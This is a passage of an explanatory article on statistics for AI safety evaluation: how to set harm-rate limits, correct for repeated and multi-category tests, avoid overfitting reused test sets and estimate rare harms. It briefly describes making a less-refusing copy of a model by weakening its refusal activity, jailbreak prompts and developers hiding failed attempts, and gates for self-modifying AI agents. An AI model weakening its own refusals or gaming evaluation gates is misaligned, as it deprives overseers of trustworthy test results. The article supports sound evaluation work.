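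In one experiment, they degraded a system's answers to chemistry questions, and an auditor who knew where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 labels to prove it. They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, against a threshold of 83%. By the same arithmetic as for harm rates, an auditor who bet on that category from the start would reach an e-value of 20 after about 20 labels. That is far fewer than the 332 prompts needed for a harm limit, because 58% and 83% are far apart, whereas nearly every response is harmless at a harm rate of either 0.1% or 1%.

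Neither kind of test can replace the other. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 10% of the prompts in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and to no others. Its overall harm rate is 0.5%, so it meets a 1% limit on the average but fails an audit that applies the same limit to each group. A weak auditor, however, may pass a bad system. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, auditors who followed strategies fixed in advance often missed the failure mode and passed the systems. Passing shows that a system has no failure modes only if the auditor would eventually have found any that existed.

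### Testing successive versions

A developer whose model fails will usually retrain it and return with a new version. Suppose m versions are all exactly at the limit, and the tester gives each one a fresh set of prompts and a 5% error level. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵐ

If each version has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an independent test, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 23% for five versions, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. This can happen without the developer intending to cheat, because retraining that doesn't affect the harm rate has the same effect as taking the test again.

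These figures are the worst case. If every version has a harm rate of 2%, the plan that allows one harmful response in 473 passes at least one of 20 versions only about 1.5% of the time. Versions under the limit can't cause a false pass, so a developer who fixes the problem at the second attempt adds no risk after that.

The tester can cap the total risk at 5% by dividing it among the versions. With ten versions planned, each gets 0.5%, and a zero-failure test then takes 528 prompts instead of 299. If the number of versions is unknown, version t can receive 5%/[t(t + 1)]. These shares never total more than 5%, however many versions are tested. The first version gets 2.5% and needs 368 clean responses, and the tenth gets 0.045% and needs 766. The number of prompts rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error level.

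*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides an error budget in this way among updates that an AI agent proposes to itself. Its guarantee holds only if the agent freezes each candidate before anyone collects a fresh sample to test it. A gate for successive models needs the same rule and a record of every attempt. Without that record, a developer could privately test ten versions and report only the one that passed, hiding the other nine attempts.

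Regulators of medical software face a related problem when a company updates an approved product. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies "bio-creep", the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to be about as good as the last. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under policies without error control. Comparing every version with the same fixed harm limit keeps the reference point from moving, but the risk from repeated tests remains. The paper's proposed policies test updates only on newly collected data.

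### Reusing a test set

New prompts are expensive, so testers often reuse old ones. The risk depends on what the developer learns from each test. Suppose a model with a harm rate of 2% gives nine harmful responses to 473 prompts, and the tester sends the developer those nine prompts. The developer trains the model to refuse them, and nothing else changes. The new version gives no harmful responses to the same 473 prompts, but its harm rate on new prompts is still about 2%. Dividing the error level among the tests can't correct this, because the new version was trained on some of the test prompts, so they are no longer a random sample for estimating its harm rate.

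A developer can overfit to a test set without seeing its contents. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to a classifier, learned only whether each was approved, and made further changes in whichever direction had been approved. The original classifier was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With a reused set of 100 cases and a 10% error level for each test, the procedure approved at least one inferior version in 75% of simulations. The approved versions appeared to have improved while their real performance declined.

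The tester can restore the guarantee by reporting only pass or fail and lowering the error level for each test. After t − 1 verdicts there are at most 2^(t−1) possible histories, and the developer's next version can depend on the test set only through that history. Adding these up over ten rounds gives at most 1,023 possible tests. If the tester divides the 5% error level by 1,023, a zero-failure test needs 988 prompts, and the same 988 can be used for all ten versions. Using a fresh set for each version, with an error level of 0.5% per test, would take up to 5,280 prompts.

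If testing stops at the first pass, another test happens only if every earlier version failed, so the developer learns nothing from the results that could help fit later versions to the test set. Dividing the error level by ten is then enough, and one secret set of 528 prompts can serve for all ten versions.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting argument to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Its method, REUSE, returns only the decision and divides the error level over all possible histories. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the method compared them with the current version on a reused test set. Existing methods made up to 20.7% false promotions (promotions of a new version that was no better), while REUSE made none. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04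 percentage points of the best alternatives. The experiments tested for improvement rather than against a fixed limit, but the argument about histories applies to both.

Testers who want to publish scores can take some reassurance from an analysis of over 100 machine-learning competitions, cited by Allouah and Duchi (2026) in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, which found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of a leaderboard. But their own simulations show that more detailed feedback can increase the risk. A simulated attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two language models and used the scores to build a final system. When the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score, the final system falsely appeared to be the best in 49% of trials. When it also revealed how each promising submission did on separate tasks, the final system did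 so in 95%. The paper leaves open how often ordinary developers would run into this problem.

A safety report that lists scores for a dozen harm categories gives developers this more detailed kind of feedback. Even a pass-or-fail result protects the test set only if the prompts stay secret, which is difficult when the tester sends them through the developer's servers. The developer could log the prompts and train the next version on them, so a tester who plans to reuse a set needs either an agreement that prohibits logging or a copy of the model to run elsewhere.

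## Passing many harm-category limits at once

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has to meet limits in several harm categories, such as the twelve in AILuminate. If the risk of a false pass is 5% in each category, the overall risk across all twelve can be much larger, depending on what the developer concludes from the results.

| Rule | Error to limit to 5% | Error level for each of twelve tests |
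|---|---|---|
| Release the model only if every category proves safe | Releasing a model with any category at or over its limit | 5% |
| Fail the model if any category shows a proven breach | Failing a model that meets every limit | 0.42% |
| Publish a list of the categories that passed | Putting at least one false pass on the list | 0.42%, or somewhat more with Holm's procedure |

### Requiring every category to pass

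Suppose the developer releases a model only if it passes a proof-of-safety gate in all twelve categories. The error to avoid is releasing a model that is at or over the limit in at least one of them. Say that category is violent crime. The model can't be released without passing the violent-crime gate, so

P(passes all twelve gates) ≤ P(passes the violent-crime gate) ≤ 5%

The same argument works for any other category, so the developer can test each category at the ordinary 5% level and still have at most a 5% risk of clearing a model that is over the limit in any category.

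Berger (1980) proved this result for factory inspection in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, after finding no textbook that covered products that must meet several standards at once. Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. *Familial inference* (2022) credits the method to Berger's 1982 paper and calls it an intersection-union test. The name refers to the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is a union (violent crime is over its limit, or hate is, or privacy is), and the claim to be proved is an intersection (every category is under its limit).

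The proof holds even if results in different categories are related, because passing all twelve gates is never more likely than passing one particular gate. It therefore still applies when a tester uses the same 20 jailbreaks in every category, although one successful jailbreak can then raise all twelve counts. Each gate must still be valid by itself, so the tester has to allow for related prompts within a category.

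A developer needs to correct for multiple tests when there are several ways to reach a false conclusion. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that there is only one way here, because the model has to pass every test before the developer can draw any conclusion.

By the same reasoning, if the tester computes an ordinary 95% upper bound for each category, the largest of the twelve is a valid 95% upper bound on the highest harm rate. It can be too low only if the worst category's own bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean responses in every category, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that all twelve harm rates are under 0.30%.

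### Is the test too strict?

Berger also showed that the false-pass risk is highest when one category is exactly at its limit and the others are well below theirs. When several categories are at their limits, the risk can be far lower. As *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes, two independent tests at the 5% level will both wrongly pass only 0.25% of the time.

In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object to this strictness in US guidance on drug trials. A drug that must show two effects but has neither would pass two independent tests at the 2.5% level only 0.06% of the time. Testing each effect at about 15.8% would raise that chance to the intended 2.5% and make it easier for good drugs to pass. They acknowledge that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related.

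Their adjustment also depends on the drug having neither effect. If the drug has one effect, strongly enough to pass that test almost every time, the risk of wrongly approving it is close to 15.8%. The problem grows with the number of tests. With twelve independent gates, the same adjustment would set the error level for each gate at 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. A model with eleven harmless categories and one exactly at the limit would then be released 78% of the time. Safety training could plausibly produce such a model by fixing most categories and missing one, so a harm gate should keep the 5% level for each category.

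### How often good models fail

Requiring twelve passes makes false fails much more common. If the results are independent, the probability of passing every gate is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. The table shows the effect on a model with a harm rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of a 1% limit. All four plans hold false passes to 5%.

| Plan for each category | Total prompts | Passes one category | Passes all twelve |
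|---|---|---|---|
| (299, 0) | 3,588 | 74% | 3% |
| (473, 1) | 5,676 | 92% | 36% |
| (628, 2) | 7,536 | 97% | 73% |
| (773, 3) | 9,276 | 99.2% | 91% |

The zero-failure plan rarely passes this model, even though the model is far below every limit. The plan requires all 3,588 responses to be harmless, and a model with this harm rate gives between three and four harmful responses on average. Allowing three failures in each category takes about two and a half times as many prompts but passes the model 30 times as often.

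To find the power that each gate needs, the tester starts with the desired chance of passing all of them. For 80% with twelve independent gates, the power g of each gate must satisfy

g¹² = 0.80, so g = 0.80^(1/12) = 98.2%

Even if the gates are not independent, the probability of failing at least one is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of failing each. The tester can therefore divide the allowed 20% by twelve, which gives each gate a false-fail risk of 1.67%, or a power of 98.3%. This more cautious requirement is only slightly higher than the one for independent gates.

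Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, derived this second rule for experiments at Spotify. The company releases a change to its app only if several "guardrail" metrics show that the change hasn't made things worse by more than a set margin. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. They write that they know of no earlier discussion of this correction to power in the literature on online experiments, although statisticians already knew about it.

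For models closer to the limit, the extra power takes many more prompts. If a model's harm rate in one category is half of a 1% limit, testing that category with 80% power takes 1,941 prompts. If its rate is half the limit in all twelve categories, testing each with 1,941 prompts passes the model less than 10% of the time. By the normal approximation, an 80% chance of passing all twelve requires about 3,900 prompts per category, or 47,000 in total.

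Dependence between categories doesn't affect the 5% guarantee, but it does affect the model's chance of passing all twelve gates. With the plan (628, 2), that chance is 73% if the categories are independent. It could be as low as 69% if failures never coincide, or as high as 97% if they always do. Shared jailbreaks would tend to make failures coincide, which helps a good model because it then has fewer separate ways to fail.

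A better test could reduce false fails, but only to a limited extent. Berger cites an earlier theorem that, under certain conditions, the intersection-union test is the most powerful non-random rule under which a better result never turns a pass into a fail. Liu and Berger later constructed a more powerful test than the standard one for normally distributed measurements with known variances and correlations (*Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, 1993). Counts of rare harms don't fit that description, and a developer would probably find it easier to run more prompts than to find a better test.

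### Failing a model for any proven breach

The risks change if a regulator uses the proof-of-breach rule and fails a model when any category shows a significant breach. Each category is now a separate opportunity to fail a model that meets every limit. If the model is exactly at all twelve limits and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹² = 46%

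The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false conclusion in a stated set of tests. The simplest way to control it is to divide the error level equally among the tests, as a tester can also do for successive versions of a model. With this method, called the Bonferroni correction, each of twelve tests gets 5%/12, or about 0.42%. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate false-alarm probabilities, so the family-wise rate stays at or below 5% even if the tests are dependent.

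If the M tests are independent, the tester can use a slightly higher significance level for each than α/M. *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives* (2025) gives this level as 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M). For twelve tests and α = 5%, it is 0.43% instead of 0.42%, so assuming independence makes almost no difference.

The correction protects the developer but makes real breaches harder to detect. Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 prompts per category against a 1% limit. The correction raises the number of harmful responses needed to declare a breach in a category from 16 to 20. A model exactly at every limit then fails about 4% of the time instead of 44%, but the chance of catching a category with a 2% harm rate falls from 85% to 53%.

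Under Spotify's full rule, a change can go ahead only if every guardrail passes and no metric declines significantly. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the error level among the tests for declines, because each could wrongly block a good change, but run each guardrail test at the full level.

### Publishing a list of passes

A developer may instead publish a separate result for each category, so that buyers can see where the model passed. If the model is exactly at the limit in every category, twelve zero-failure tests of 299 prompts produce at least one false pass 46% of the time. Bonferroni reduces this to 5% or less by requiring

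0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/12

for each category, which raises n from 299 to 546. The total rises from 3,588 prompts to 6,552. With 40 categories, each would need 666 prompts.

A developer can avoid the correction by promising beforehand to publish either all twelve passes or none. The developer then publishes a false pass only if the model passes every gate, including one it should have failed, and the risk of that is at most 5% by the intersection-union argument. The extra 247 prompts per category are needed only if the developer wants to be able to publish a partial list.

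Some statisticians would not apply a multiple-testing correction to the partial list either. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that running more tests raises the chance that at least one result is false, but not the chance that any particular one is. On this view, a claim about one category needs only the ordinary 5% test, whatever else the developer tested.

That reasoning works for a buyer who chose the category before seeing the results. A company that sells medical software might care only about specialized advice, and its 5% risk is the same whether the developer tested one category or twelve. The reasoning doesn't work for an advertisement that mentions only the categories the model passed, because the results determined which claims appeared. It also doesn't work for a buyer who relies on the whole list and would be harmed by any error in it.

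The opposite mistake is to correct for every test an institution ever runs. Niehaus and colleagues point out that a drug regulator will almost certainly make at least one false approval across all its decisions, but would approve almost nothing if it tried to keep that probability at 5%. A sensible family of tests contains those that support one decision or one published claim. The tester should define it before seeing the data, as Kotawala (2026) did for public leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. In that study, correcting for 40 comparisons between models roughly doubled the number of questions needed to confirm a given difference.

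### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure offers the same protection as Bonferroni but never passes fewer categories. It uses the p-value for each category, which is the probability that a model exactly at the limit would produce as few harmful responses as the test found, or fewer. With twelve categories, the tester does the following:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, the next with 5%/10, and so on, until the last is compared with 5%.
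3. Stop at the first p-value that is over its cutoff. Every category before it passes, and the rest do not.

Suppose each of 12 categories has 600 prompts and a 1% limit. Ten categories produce no harmful responses, one produces one, and one produces two. The p-values are 0.24% for each category with none, 1.7% for the category with one, and 6.1% for the category with two. The Bonferroni correction uses a cutoff of 5%/12 = 0.42% for every category, so only the ten with no harmful responses pass. Under Holm's method, those ten pass first, and the category with one harmful response also passes because its cutoff is 5%/2 = 2.5%. The last category fails because its p-value is above its 5% cutoff.

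The cutoffs can rise without increasing the risk because a false pass is possible only in a category that is really at or over its limit. If there are three such categories, at most nine others can pass before the first false pass, so the cutoff at that point is no higher than 5%/3. For a false pass to occur, at least one of the three would need a p-value that low, which has a probability of at most 3 × 5%/3 = 5%. The same argument works for any number of bad categories and doesn't require independence.

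Holm's method gives a model a better chance of passing than Bonferroni does, but it doesn't provide a simple upper bound for each category. Schultzberg and colleagues use Bonferroni partly for this reason, since the confidence intervals that match Holm's decisions are complicated and don't always have finite limits. A Bonferroni bound is easy to calculate by using the 0.42% error level in the exact formula. After 1,000 clean responses, the bound is 0.55%, compared with 0.30% at the 5% level. The developer can publish twelve such bounds with at least a 95% chance that all of them hold, and readers can compare each one with their own limit.

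A tester who checks the results repeatedly can use a version of Holm's procedure for e-values. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit the probability of ever publishing a false comparison between models, however many times the leaderboard is updated. The method raises the usual cutoff of 20 by adding the difference between 20 and each e-value below it.

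Under this rule, with a 1% harm limit and a bet on 0.1%, all twelve categories can pass after 332 clean responses each, because every e-value has then reached 20. If one category has a harmful response among its 332, its e-value is only about 2, and the cutoff for the others rises to 20 + 18 = 38. They would each need 402 clean responses if that e-value stayed at 2. Under Bonferroni, the cutoff would be 20 × 12 = 240, and each category would need 606. The rule works because an average of e-values is also an e-value. A bad category can pass only if the average over all the bad categories is at least 20, which happens with probability at most 5%.

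### Different selections from the same data

The choice of correction can change a real decision. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied rules for choosing the better of two AI responses from people's ratings on four criteria. A rule could leave a comparison undecided when the criteria conflicted. They measured how often each rule's choice was the opposite of the same person's overall preference, and set a limit of 2.5% on that rate. The rate measures disagreement with people rather than harm, but the test has the same form as a harm gate.

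They tested seven rules on 21,044 comparisons. The most permissive, called E.25, averaged the four ratings and chose the response that was ahead by at least 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. It disagreed with people in 404 of 17,621 cases, or 2.3%. With a Bonferroni correction for seven rules, its upper bound was 2.58%, so it failed. Its p-value was 4.0%, the largest of the seven. Under the Holm correction, the other six rules passed first, so the cutoff for E.25 was 5% and it passed.

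From each of four shortlists, the study selected the passing rule that decided the most comparisons. Under Bonferroni, the four selected rules decided between 65% and 80% of the comparisons in a later dataset. Under Holm, the study selected E.25 from every shortlist, and it decided 88%. E.25 disagreed with people in 1.9% of the later cases, which met the limit, so Bonferroni had rejected an acceptable rule.

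The result under Holm's correction depended on the comparisons being independent, though. The dataset didn't identify the participants, some of whom may have contributed several comparisons. When Pan and colleagues repeated the calculation with an effective sample size of 75% of the original, E.25 failed under Holm as well. This amount of clustering would be modest compared with that in the reading and mathematics tests described earlier, and Pan and colleagues had no way to measure the actual amount. When a result passes one valid correction and fails another, it is close enough to the limit that the assumptions about the data deserve at least as much attention as the choice of correction.

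They also required a rule to meet the 2.5% limit separately in six groups defined by country and age. Both corrections then selected a more cautious rule that decided 65% of later comparisons. They divided the error level by 42 (seven rules times six groups), which makes all 42 bounds valid together. Dividing by seven would have been enough for the narrower claim that the selected rule meets the limit in every group, because each rule has to pass in all six groups and the intersection-union argument applies within each rule.

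A developer who tests seven versions of a model and releases the best one that passes is in the same position as Pan and colleagues. The developer needs to correct for testing seven versions, just as for repeated attempts, but not for testing twelve categories within each version.

### False discovery rate

With hundreds of tests, even Holm can be very strict, so researchers often control the false discovery rate instead. For a list of passed categories, this is the expected share of the list that is false, counted as zero if the list is empty. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the tester ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

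p-value at rank i ≤ 5% × i/m

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the categories by p-value, smallest first, and finds the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its cutoff. Every category up to that rank passes. With twelve categories, the cutoffs rise from 0.42% to 5%, as they do under Holm, but much faster, so the sixth is 2.5% rather than 0.71%. The standard guarantee on the false discovery rate requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

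Suppose six categories are so safe that they always pass and six are exactly at their limits. If the tests are independent, the list of passes contains at least one false pass about 16% of the time. The false discovery rate is only 2.5%, because a list with a false pass usually has just one, alongside six correct passes. If the developer adds twelve more categories that always pass, the chance of at least one false pass rises to over 21%, while the false discovery rate falls. A developer could therefore weaken the test for dangerous categories by adding harmless ones.

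The average also treats all false passes alike, though wrongly clearing a model on indiscriminate weapons is far more serious than wrongly clearing it on defamation. A model that helps people build such weapons is unacceptable even if its eleven other passes are correct. For severe harms, the developer should control the probability of even one false pass.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense in a search for problems. A tester might check 500 narrow topics for breaches and send the flagged ones to experts. If one in 20 flagged topics turns out to have no breach, the experts lose some time. But the tester finds more of the real problems because the cutoffs are less strict.

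### Pooled rates

A developer could avoid multiple tests by pooling all twelve categories into one harm rate, but the pooled rate can hide a high rate in one category. If every category has the same number of prompts, a model with a 12% harm rate in one category and none in the other eleven would have a pooled rate of 1%.

A model with a 6% harm rate in one category and no harm in the others would give about 60 harmful responses in a test of 12,000 prompts, including 1,000 in that category. The exact 95% upper bound on the pooled rate would be 0.62%, so the model would easily pass a pooled limit of 1%. It would clearly fail a separate limit on the bad category, where 60 of 1,000 responses were harmful.

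Pan and colleagues found a real example in their later data. The decisions made by one of their rules differed from people's in 0.97% of cases overall, well under the 2.5% limit. In most of the cases it decided, no criterion favored the other response. In another 723, three criteria favored one response and the fourth favored the other, and the rule's decisions differed from people's 3.9% of the time. These 723 cases were only 3% of the total, so they had little effect on the average.

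The pooled rate also depends on how many prompts the tester assigns to each category. Adding 12,000 prompts from categories where the model never causes harm would double the size of the test and halve the pooled rate without making the model any safer. If a pooled limit is supposed to describe ordinary use, each category should count in proportion to how often users make such requests. Even then, a rare category can have a very high harm rate and barely change the pooled rate.

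Pooling allows a stricter limit with the same number of prompts. Testing 1,000 prompts in one category can't show that its harm rate is under 0.1%, even if there are no harmful responses, but 12,000 prompts across all twelve categories can show that the pooled rate is under 0.1% with up to six harmful responses. A developer can use both kinds of limit, for example 0.1% for the pooled rate and 1% for each category. If the model must pass the pooled test and all twelve category tests, each test can use the 5% level. The pooled test can reuse the data from the category tests, because the intersection-union argument doesn't require separate data.

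### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

When every category must pass, each one first needs enough prompts for a zero-failure plan. With a 1% limit, that is 299 prompts per category, so a developer who divides 3,000 prompts equally among twelve categories has only 250 for each and can't clear any model. Stricter limits require many more prompts. If the limit is 0.1% for indiscriminate weapons and 1% for the other eleven categories, the minimum is 2,995 + 11 × 299 = 6,284 prompts, nearly half of them for weapons.

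The developer should then assign the remaining prompts to the categories where the model is most likely to fail by chance. Suppose there are 6,000 prompts and every limit is 1%. The developer expects, based on a pilot test, a harm rate of 0.2% for privacy and 0.02% for each other category.

| Allocation | Prompts used | Passes privacy | Passes the other eleven | Passes all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
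| (473, 1) for every category | 5,676 | 76% | 95% | 72% |
| (773, 3) for privacy, (473, 1) for the rest | 5,976 | 93% | 95% | 89% |

Adding 300 prompts to the privacy category reduces the chance of a false fail from 28% to 11%. Spreading them over all twelve categories would give each only 25 more, which isn't enough to allow a second harmful response in any of them. The false-pass risk stays at or below 5% under either allocation, even if the pilot was wrong, provided the developer sets the plans before the main test and leaves the pilot responses out of its results.

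The error level can also vary with the severity of the harm. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) includes a version of the intersection-union proof in which each test has its own error level, and the overall level is the largest of them. A developer could use 1% for weapons and 5% for the other eleven categories. Clearing the weapons category would then take at least 459 prompts instead of 299, and a model over the weapons limit would have at most a 1% chance of release, however well it did in the other categories.

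## Rates too low to count and rates after release

Some limits are too strict for any practical test that only counts failures. If the limit is one in a million, for example, a zero-failure plan needs about three million prompts. Three recent papers propose ways to learn more from a smaller test by using information that a simple count leaves out, mainly the probability that a model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes.

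### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first sampled 10,000 responses from each of five small open models to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These percentages are shares of requests, not harm rates per response, but they show that many requests have a low, nonzero harm rate.

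Those measurements took over three million responses per model. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a copy of the model that refuses less often, by weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. They then sample responses from the copy and correct for the difference:

estimated harm rate = average of [h × P(original) / P(copy)]

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and the two P's are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to that exact response.

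Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt 0.01% of the time and the copy does so 50% of the time, with every harmful response 5,000 times more likely from the copy. Each harmful response from the copy counts as 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate for the original is (250/5,000)/500 = 0.01%. Sampling the original directly would take about five million responses for the same precision.

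The method is less reliable when the copy makes only some kinds of harm more likely. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of harmful response 0.01% of the time, and the copy gives it just as often. The true total rate is then 0.02%, but about 95% of 500-sample runs include no response of the second kind and give an estimate near 0.01%. Nearly all the others include one, which has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 0.21%. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but most single runs give about half the true rate and show no sign of the error.

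A copy that gives some responses more often must give others less often. If the harmful ones become rarer, a clean run from the copy is weaker evidence than one from the original. The method therefore can't produce an upper bound that supports a pass unless the tester assumes the copy fails in the same ways as the original.

The estimate can support a fail, although the paper doesn't use it that way. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true rate, so by the argument behind e-values, it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. An estimate of 0.1% therefore supports the claim that the true rate is at least 0.005%.

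In the experiments, the method matched direct estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It could estimate rates of about 0.01% from 500 samples. Lower estimates are hard to check. The paper puts one of Phi-4's rates at 5 × 10⁻¹², but even 10,000 harmless responses to that prompt would rule out only rates above 0.03%. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

A tester who knows one prompt's rate accurately still knows little about the rates of similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewording of the prompt with a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² had a rate of 0.15%. Even if a tester knew the rates for 313 random prompts exactly, and all were practically zero, the guaranteed 95% upper bound for new prompts would still be 0.95%.

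### Adding up known harmful responses

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on a prompt's harm rate that has no sampling error. A model writes one token at a time, so its possible responses to a prompt form a branching tree. The probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A search program follows the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Whenever the judge labels one harmful, the program adds its probability to a total. The branches don't overlap, so the total can't exceed the prompt's true harm rate, even if the search misses many harmful branches.

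The proof assumes that the judge is correct and that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. It applies to one prompt, with the same temperature and other sampling settings as the search.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. At a temperature of 1.0, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound on the harm rate of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 5.2%, which corresponds to a sample of about 70 responses. The upper bound from sampling is more than 100,000 times the lower bound from the search. Other searches gave much smaller lower bounds, including one of 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ for Phi-4.

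A lower bound like this can show that a model fails a limit, but not that it passes. The bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ would prove a breach if the limit for the prompt were one in ten million, but would not settle whether the model met a limit of one in 100,000. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety", but this is true only if the limit is below the lower bound. For a limit on a whole population of requests, the tester must multiply the bound by the prompt's share of those requests. If one request in 10,000 used this wording, the prompt would add only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the overall lower bound.

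In principle, the tester could use the same tree to get an upper bound on the harm rate, by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. To show that the harm rate is under one in 100,000, the search would have to list harmless responses that together account for 99.999% of the probability. That is impractical in most cases because a model can word a refusal in so many ways.

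### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test set of prompts to forecast the harm rate of the worst prompt in a much larger set. They convert each prompt's harm rate, θ, to a score, −log(−log θ). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and extend the line to get the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a line like this for many distributions.

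The line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log θ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have harm rates of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have rates of at least 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log θ falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should elicit harm about 1.7% of the time.

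The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the top 0.1% had started at 10⁻³, the same calculation would give 18%, and if they had started at 10⁻⁵, it would give 0.03%. The actual method fits ten points instead of two, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer.

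The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

The method's forecasts come with no guarantee, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for later work. Their main forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so treating them as 95% upper bounds would lead to an error rate far above the stated 5%.

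A limit on the harm rate concerns the average prompt, not the worst one. Forecasts of "aggregate risk", the chance that at least one of n prompts produces harm, are more relevant to such a limit because this chance averages 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the harm rate. In that experiment, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20. All the forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments covered deployments no more than about 1,000 times the size of the test.

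### From test prompts to users' prompts

Even an exact confidence bound applies only to the population the test prompts came from. Users may send a different mix, as in this example with a 1% limit.

| | Harm rate | Share of test prompts | Share of users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.1% | 90% | 70% |
| Requests framed as fiction | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall harm rate | | 0.59% | 1.57% |

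The model behaves the same way in both columns, but it is under the limit in the test and over it in use. The verdict changes when fictional requests make up more than about 18% of the total. A larger test would only measure the 0.59% more precisely.

To draw conclusions about users, the tester needs an assumption that links the two populations, the simplest being that the test prompts are a random sample of users' prompts. Otherwise, the tester can measure each group separately and weight each result by that group's share of users' prompts, as in the last column. This assumes that the test prompts in each group resemble the users' prompts in that group, and that no group is missing from the test.

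A weaker assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than r times as common among users as in the test. The users' harm rate is then at most r times the test's rate. In the example, r is 3, so the upper bound on the test's rate would have to be under 0.33% to show that the users' rate is under 1%. Without such an assumption, users might send kinds of prompts that the test never included, and the harm rate on those prompts could be anything.

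*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's test results with rates in ordinary use. The company's "Challenging Prompts" tests use real prompts that previously caused models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 6.7% of the test prompts about sexual content, but only 0.11% of its responses in ordinary use were unsafe in that category. For nonviolent wrongdoing, it gave no unsafe responses in the test, but about 11 in every 100,000 responses in ordinary use were unsafe.

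### Simulating a deployment

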